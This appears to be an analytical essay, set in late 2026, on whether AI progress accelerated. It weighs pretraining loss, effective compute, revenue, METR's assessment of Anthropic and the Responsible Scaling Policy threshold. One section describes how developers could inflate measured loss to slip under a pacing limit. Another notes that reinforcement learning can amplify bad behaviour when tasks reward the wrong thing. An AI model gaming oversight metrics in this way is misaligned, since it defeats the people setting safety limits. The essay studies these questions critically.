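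METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months does not settle the question either. It comes from a trend fitted across many models, so a slowdown in the last few months would barely change it. *METR Time Horizons* also forecast that the slower pace might return as late as 2027. If the fast pace continues, larger training runs or better methods may be sustaining it after the effect of reinforcement learning has weakened.

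## Measures that do not depend on product releases

A developer could avoid many of the problems above by measuring every model when training ends, or when its own staff start using the model. Postponing a launch would not change the measurement date, and models that were never sold would still count. Product names would matter less, because several products can share one model. No published measure fully meets this standard, but several come closer than a list of launches does.

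### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning and other later training then turn this base model into a product. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text that was not in its training data:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 40% has a loss of 0.92, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69, so lower is better. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

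The tester doesn't have to choose an effort setting, a harness or a number of attempts. Private text also reduces the risk that a model has memorized the answers. Lockwood notes in *GPT 4.5* that OpenAI's staff consider the company's own codebase their best test of this kind because they know it isn't public.

### OpenAI's curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's code. The post, published on 22 November, proposes that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data from OpenAI and Anthropic.

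| OpenAI model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a hinge, two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10.

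The ratio is so large partly because the first slope includes a long stall, as in the hinge fit to the ECI. If GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, the loss fell by about 0.08 in the year before GPT-4, half the 2026 rate. The loss then hardly changed for almost three years, except with GPT-4.5, which was an unusually large model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure.

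gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was simply catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the base model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of only 0.04 a year. If OpenAI has now used up its backlog and returns to that average, its best model in November 2027 should have a loss of about 0.69. If the 2026 rate lasts, the loss should be about 0.58. The data so far fit both explanations.

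Release timing has some effect on the chart but can explain very little of the bend. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says the dates are those of release or evaluation, not training. But by the formula for a changing release lag, OpenAI would have had to shorten its lag by about four and a half years in nine months to produce a sevenfold change.

### Anthropic's curve

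Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own losses, which include three unreleased models.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
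| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the November model, it fell by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. But this comparison mixes two kinds of date, because Mythos Preview is dated by its announcement and the November model has no release date. If Anthropic finished Mythos Preview three months before announcing it, the later rate drops to 0.030 a year, 1.5 times the earlier one. Among the models Anthropic has announced, the loss fell by between 0.02 and 0.03 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, at most slightly faster than before.

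METR also finds Anthropic's speed-up less clear than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One reason is that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, so there was no long stall to make the later decline look steep.

The levels of the two curves are not comparable, because each company tests on its own code. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 may be lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 only because Anthropic's code is more predictable. The loss also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models assign the same probability to a whole file, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token could be 0.90 and 1.00.

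oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) therefore reports that only the slopes can be compared. Even the slopes depend on the text and the tokens, so the slope ratio within each curve is a safer comparison. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new way of dividing text that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. That could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it cannot explain a bend in 2026.

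### What loss misses

Kaplan's first objection to treating loss as a limit on AI development is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. The AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, measures models after all their training and ranks several of them very differently than loss does.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
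| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024. Scores rose 10 points across the three Sonnets with no visible change in loss. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

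Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress is not reflected in a base model's loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear fit predicted each model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. With loss held constant, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the open-weight frontier's rise of 13.3 points a year. The proportion could differ for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose training after the base model may be more extensive.

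Loss and capability scores have also changed pace at different times. In 2024, the ECI sped up while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell sharply, but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. Noise could still hide a modest rise in the ECI's slope after nine months, but a sevenfold rise would be obvious.

As a possible explanation, METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Better use of those tokens could raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes, and the balance between this kind of improvement and reductions in loss may have shifted over time.

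### How developers could manipulate loss

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer under a limit could easily make its model's loss look worse. It could change how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or leave the test text in a format that the model rarely sees. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. A developer has more to lose by making a product score worse on capability tests, because it must either weaken the product or misreport its results.

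*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might disagree about whether a new training objective was also a trick.

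A developer that began inflating its loss in 2026 would hide an acceleration, and one that began training on text that more closely resembles its test text would create a false one. Toby Ord raised the second possibility about OpenAI because recent models train on more code. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though Ivanov measured only open-weight models.

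Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which is a safety risk because it can amplify bad behaviour when a training task rewards the wrong thing. This objection applies to using loss alone as a limit, so it doesn't count against using loss to measure progress.

### Effective compute

A fall in loss does not show whether a developer used better methods or just more computing power. Effective compute separates the two:

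effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how far improvements in methods and data have reduced the compute needed for a given capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. For example, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, using methods six times as efficient as those of the base year, has an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

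Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so a large change in the growth rate of effective compute can produce a fairly small change in the slope of the capability trend. The table assumes that training compute normally grows fourfold a year. The sixfold growth in efficiency is an estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

| Case | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute | Rate of progress |
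|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual year | 4× | 6× | 24× | 1.0 |
| Unusually large training run | 8× | 6× | 48× | 1.2 |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 4× | 36× | 144× | 1.6 |
| Overall progress doubles | 4× | 144× | 576× | 2.0 |

An unusually large training run causes only a one-time jump in capabilities if compute then returns to its usual growth rate, whereas faster algorithmic progress makes capabilities improve faster for as long as it lasts.

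Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If training compute had stopped growing, algorithmic efficiency would have had to grow 24-fold a year, instead of sixfold, to keep capability on its old trend. Algorithmic progress could therefore accelerate sharply while capability keeps growing at the same rate. But Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ is only an upper limit, and testing for such an acceleration would require knowing each model's training compute.

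Outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed actually used and the length of training. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. If this error has grown over time, analysts will have overestimated how fast compute grew and underestimated how fast efficiency improved.

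To check efficiency, an analyst can find the least compute anyone used each year to reach a fixed score. This method misses compute that developers use outside the main training run, so a small model trained on text from a much larger one could look more efficient than it was. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and 机器之心 explains that developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

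The two factors may also depend on each other. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that some new algorithms may work only at larger scales. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

### Activity inside the labs

The three figures that Anthropic proposed in September 2026 describe the process of building models rather than the models' abilities. Each can change without any change in the rate of progress:

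- **AI's share of AI research.** Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's first figure. It could rise because staff hand over more routine work, or because Anthropic changes what counts as "leading".
- **Oversight of AI agents.** This could improve with better monitoring software, or worsen because staff use more agents. It is a measure of control and gives no direct evidence of speed.
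- **The division of computing power.** Research could get a larger share because customer demand fell or because a new data centre opened.

The September figures are a snapshot, so they don't measure change over time. Anthropic would need to repeat the measurements with the same definitions to do that, and it expects the figures to shift if companies agree to slow development.

Even a large rise in AI's share of research may speed up progress only slightly, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Todd estimates that if researchers became 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

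OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers more of the process, including agent use, researchers' time, the number of experiments, and an internal ECI. Measures of activity are the easiest to inflate. For example, lines of code can increase because AI writes longer programs. Outsiders also have trouble checking such evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

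### Revenue

Todd considers revenue the hardest measure to game, because it requires customers to pay. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026.

A change in market share could produce this apparent acceleration. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. In the table, the revenues of two invented companies grow by constant factors of 3.5 and 10 a year.

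| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2× |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1× |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6× |

The total grows faster every year because the faster-growing company makes up a rising share of it. Todd's test is whether Anthropic keeps growing tenfold a year once it can no longer take customers from OpenAI.

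Revenue growth rates measured over short periods are especially misleading. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which is 81-fold growth when annualized. Todd doubts that this pace could continue, because Anthropic would run out of compute to serve customers. Revenue can also change when prices change or when a new product makes an existing ability easier to use.

Todd also watches the price of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months. More capable AI would make chips more valuable, but a supply shortage would also raise the price.

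### What a real slope change would look like

If pretraining progress had really accelerated, loss on a fixed set of test text would fall faster at several developers when models are dated by the end of their training. If better algorithms were the cause, efficiency would improve faster even after adjusting for training compute. Capability scores should also rise faster within months, once developers had finished post-training, and the faster pace should last through several new base models.

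Other causes would leave different patterns. A single very large training run would lower loss and raise scores once, and then both would go back to improving at their old rates. Better reinforcement learning would raise capability while loss stayed nearly flat, as happened at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. More frequent launches would not change the trends in loss and efficiency when these are plotted by the date models were trained.

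By early December 2026, only part of the first pattern had appeared. The trend in OpenAI's loss had bent sharply and the trend in Anthropic's slightly, but METR had found no matching break in the capability indices. The most useful new evidence would be the training date and compute of each base model, followed by the losses of the next few base models.

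## The case of Anthropic's models in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's progress may have sped up again after the industry-wide change of 2024. Analysts began debating this when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and at the end of the year they still disagreed about the size and cause of the speed-up.

### Two slope ratios from one high score

In the model's system card, Anthropic compared how fast its AECI scores rose before and after a chosen breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a slope ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

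The later breakpoint gives a higher ratio because the new line has less time to climb to the same score. Suppose one model scores d points above the old trend, T years after the breakpoint, and no other model follows the breakpoint. A hinge through that score has:

new slope = old slope + d/T

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, fitted to eight models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview came 61 days (0.167 years) after Opus 4.6, so if the trend changed at Opus 4.6, the slope increased by 5.8/0.167, or about 35 points a year. An earlier breakpoint gives a smaller increase, because the gain is spread over more time and the new line is also fitted to models that were still near the old trend. The table assumes that every model before Mythos Preview was exactly on the old trend.

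| Breakpoint | Days to Mythos Preview | Models after the breakpoint | New slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 1 | 48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 2 | 26 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 190 | 3 | 21 | 1.5 |

Anthropic's own fits used a slightly steeper old slope but show the same pattern. A one-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change the ratio by 0.44 in the first row but only 0.09 in the last.

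The choice of date has a similar effect. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after the public release of Opus 4.6. The old trend was about 1.6 points lower on 24 February than on 7 April, so the same score would be 7.4 points above it instead of 5.8, and the slope ratio would be about 11. But this calculation compares an internal date with a public one and uses the finished model's score for the early version.

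### A larger model, a new rate or favourable tests

One explanation for Mythos's high score is a level jump. Mythos is a new tier above Opus and reportedly a larger model, so Anthropic may have gained about five months of progress at once by training it, without improving its models any faster afterwards. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, seems to support this because it scored only 1.0 points above the old trend, which is within the normal error.

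But Opus 4.7 came too early to rule out a change of slope. If Anthropic's rate had doubled on the day it released Opus 4.6, a model released 70 days later would be only 2.6 points above the old trend. Typical scatter is about 1.2 points, so a surplus of 1.0 doesn't clearly favour either the doubled rate or the old one.

Anthropic's choice of tests could also have raised the score, since most of the benchmarks in the AECI are its own. As a check, a straight line through the public ECI scores of the eight Claude models that set a company record, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, rises by 14.3 points a year, close to Anthropic's internal figure. The table compares later Claude models with that line, using Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

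| Model | Release date | ECI | Value of the old line | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | 156.0 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 157.6 | 0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 158.1 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 159.9 | 1.7 |

The public data doesn't include Mythos Preview, but it does include Fable 5, a model of the same class. Fable 5 scored well above the line while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 stayed on it, much as on the private index. Even the bottom of Fable 5's 90% interval, 159.3, is above the line. Favourable internal benchmarks are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the jump, although they may have enlarged it.

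### Epoch AI's test of the cyber claims

Anthropic made its boldest claims about cybersecurity. It said Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and for that reason gave the model only to selected partners.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the two skills separately. To measure exploitation, it combines about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released sixteen days later, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

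Some sceptics had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch AI found that these sceptics had often relied on tests of the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so the gap only became clear on newer ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker because no suitable unsaturated benchmark exists. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organizations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was also offering partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so the partners may have found more vulnerabilities because they searched more. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

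The exploitation result makes it hard to dismiss the whole jump as marketing, but one model above a trend isn't enough to show whether Anthropic's rate of progress had changed.

### Estimates between April and October

Later estimates mix two quantities. One is the slope ratio, which is the current pace of progress divided by the past pace. The other is Anthropic's estimate of how much faster its research goes with AI than it would without it. If hiring and AI both contribute, the slope ratio can reach 2 even if AI alone speeds up research by less than a factor of 2.

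These estimates mattered because Anthropic's safety policy included a threshold of doubled progress. In April, the company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research without fully automating it.

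In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this, because its most concrete tests had started to saturate.

Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models Anthropic had on 15 July may already have crossed its early warning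 threshold, although catastrophic risk was low.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also cites two later system cards. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. These figures are lower than most of the April range, but they are based on more models.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

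METR published the most detailed outside assessment on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The scores covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself.

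METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be checked. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

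The main published measurement is a slope ratio of 1.9 on the AECI since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic's models improve almost as much in one year as they previously did in two.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models for the fit or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its analysis, and said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption about difficulty matters because so many of Anthropic's benchmarks are nearly saturated. When a model solves almost everything in a test, the size of its lead depends largely on how hard the analyst assumes the few remaining tasks are.

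### Why the ratio falls when other developers are included

METR's slope ratio drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the analysis of Anthropic's models alone understated the company's earlier figures, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

If the earlier figures were too low, the real acceleration is smaller than it appears. Anthropic's earlier rate would have to be 36% higher, with the recent rate unchanged, to reduce the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. If other developers tune their models more, their scores are a poor standard for judging Anthropic's, and 1.9 may be closer to the true ratio.

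Public scores suggest that Anthropic was also catching up. The table shows ECI points gained per year between the release dates of Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The last column replaces Fable 5 with Claude Fable 5.2, which had reached 174 by 11 November. Ratios in brackets are relative to the rate in the first column.

| | February 2024 to September 2025 | September 2025 to June 2026 | September 2025 to November 2026 |
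|---|---|---|---|
| Best Claude model | 12.9 | 22.4 (1.7) | 24.2 (1.9) |
| Best model from any developer | 14.8 | 18.0 (1.2) | 21.5 (1.4) |

Claude 3 Opus was the leading model in February 2024. By September 2025, Anthropic's best model was three points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 the company led again. To close that gap, its models had to improve faster than the industry's. A company can catch up partly by adopting methods its rivals have already found, so its speed-up exaggerates the change at the frontier.

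The November ratios happen to match METR's 1.9 and 1.4, but METR used a different index and unreleased models. The public figures also depend on single models at each end. If Fable 5.2's true score were 171 instead of 174, the frontier ratio would fall from 1.4 to 1.3.

### What unreleased models add

A level jump and a slope change can produce the same gap above the old trend at first, but the gap stays constant after a jump and grows after a slope change. Suppose the old rate was 13.6 points a year. A jump of 6 points in April 2026 would leave Anthropic's best model 6 points above the old trend in both April and October 2026. If the rate had instead risen to 1.9 times the old one in October 2025, the gap would be about 6 points in April 2026 and about 12 by October.

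Models that Anthropic finished after Mythos Preview are therefore the best evidence for distinguishing a one-time jump from a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models are too strong to fit a single step at Mythos followed by the usual pace, although someone who saw only the public models could reasonably believe that. Including the recent unreleased models raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to Brinsa, METR also found a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump once it included the newer unreleased models.

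The public now has similar evidence from Fable 5.2. The line through the older Claude models reaches about 164 on 11 November, and Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is 10 points above it. Fable 5 was 4.4 points above the line in June. Some of the increase in this gap may come from differences between editions of the index. Two separate jumps could also produce it, for instance if Anthropic did another unusually large training run.

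METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Using that date only for the newest models would repeat the dating error described earlier. Mythos Preview reached staff six weeks before its announcement. Shortening a one-year interval by six weeks makes the rate look 13% higher, so a true ratio of 1.7 would appear as 1.9.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

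METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had seen Anthropic's figures for training compute, which outsiders can only estimate, but readers can't repeat the check from the published account. Rough arithmetic supports the conclusion. If compute normally grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, as assumed earlier, compute alone would have to grow about 70-fold a year to make progress 1.9 times as fast.

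Better methods and data must then explain most of the change, and both people and AI could have produced them. METR thinks causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By October 2026, METR judged that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading of that share, if the slope ratio is 1.9, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

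The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure of their own. The interviews suggest a mechanism. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they try many more. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of this.

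Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. The argument concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the compute that trains the final model. It uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. If labour doubles while research compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. New staff supplied some of the added labour, so AI accounts for less than 55%. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more research compute, because otherwise the researchers would be waiting for experiments to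 run.

METR's finding on training compute does not resolve this objection. However, the two estimates may differ partly because they assign credit for the speed-up differently. If Anthropic bought the extra research compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused the speed-up from that compute, but less of the speed-up is due to AI if the company would have bought it anyway.

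### What the redactions hide

Readers cannot settle these questions from METR's report, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

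The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. Outsiders can check the claim of faster progress against public scores, but they have almost no way to check the 80% share. They also cannot check METR's finding that there is no clear bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, a finding that Lorica (2026) considers significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not end the argument either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

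Anthropic said that the redacted details could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR notes that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it too has a possible conflict of interest.

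### The threshold of doubled progress

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

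Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, which would meet the first condition, and thinks AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, which would meet the second. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. In the document it filed before its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

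The baseline is a weak point in Cotra's argument. METR compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. On the public ECI, Anthropic's best models gained about 17 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about 9 a year up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate since then, 24 points a year, is 1.9 times the average for the whole period but only 1.4 times the rate of the faster eight months. METR also lists an unusually slow historical rate as a reason the true acceleration could be smaller. The answer depends on whether eight months counts as "sustained" and on how much AI was already helping then.

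Cotra also estimates how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers. Part of the growth in capability comes from training compute, so software progress must speed up more than capability overall, perhaps 2 to 3 times. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labour, so this speed-up requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as the easier ones are used up. Cotra concludes that the uplift, or multiplier on researchers' work, may now be about 10.

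In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treats this as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji reactions. How much faster labour speeds up overall progress is also uncertain. In spring, Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a labour uplift of about 40 times. If progress rises with a fixed power of labour, a 12-fold uplift would then make progress only 1.6 times as fast. If a 9-fold uplift is enough to double the pace, which is the top of Cotra's initial range, the same 12-fold uplift would make progress 2.2 times as fast.

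Other estimates of the uplift are lower. Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even an uplift of 4 was very unlikely in April. An uplift of 4 would mean that AI helped the company as much as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the newer code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded from the increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

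### Public scores and the September forecast

If the change at Anthropic had spread to the whole frontier, public scores should now be above the old trend. Epoch AI's September extrapolation predicts a frontier score of 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0.

The highest reported score is still Fable 5.2's 174. That is 5.2 points above the central forecast, or more than four months ahead of it, but one point below the upper limit. The public frontier is therefore ahead of the old trend, but not by enough to establish a second speed-up.

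The rise above the trend depends entirely on that one model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, almost three points below the central forecast for 3 December. The frontier rose 11.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, a rate of 27 points a year. But this rate is based on only two scores, so it has the same weakness as the slope ratio of 4.3 in April.

The frontier score in June 2027 should be more informative. It will be about 176 if Fable 5.2's score was mostly luck and the old trend continues, about 182 if the model marked a one-time jump, and about 190 if the rate has doubled since June 2026.
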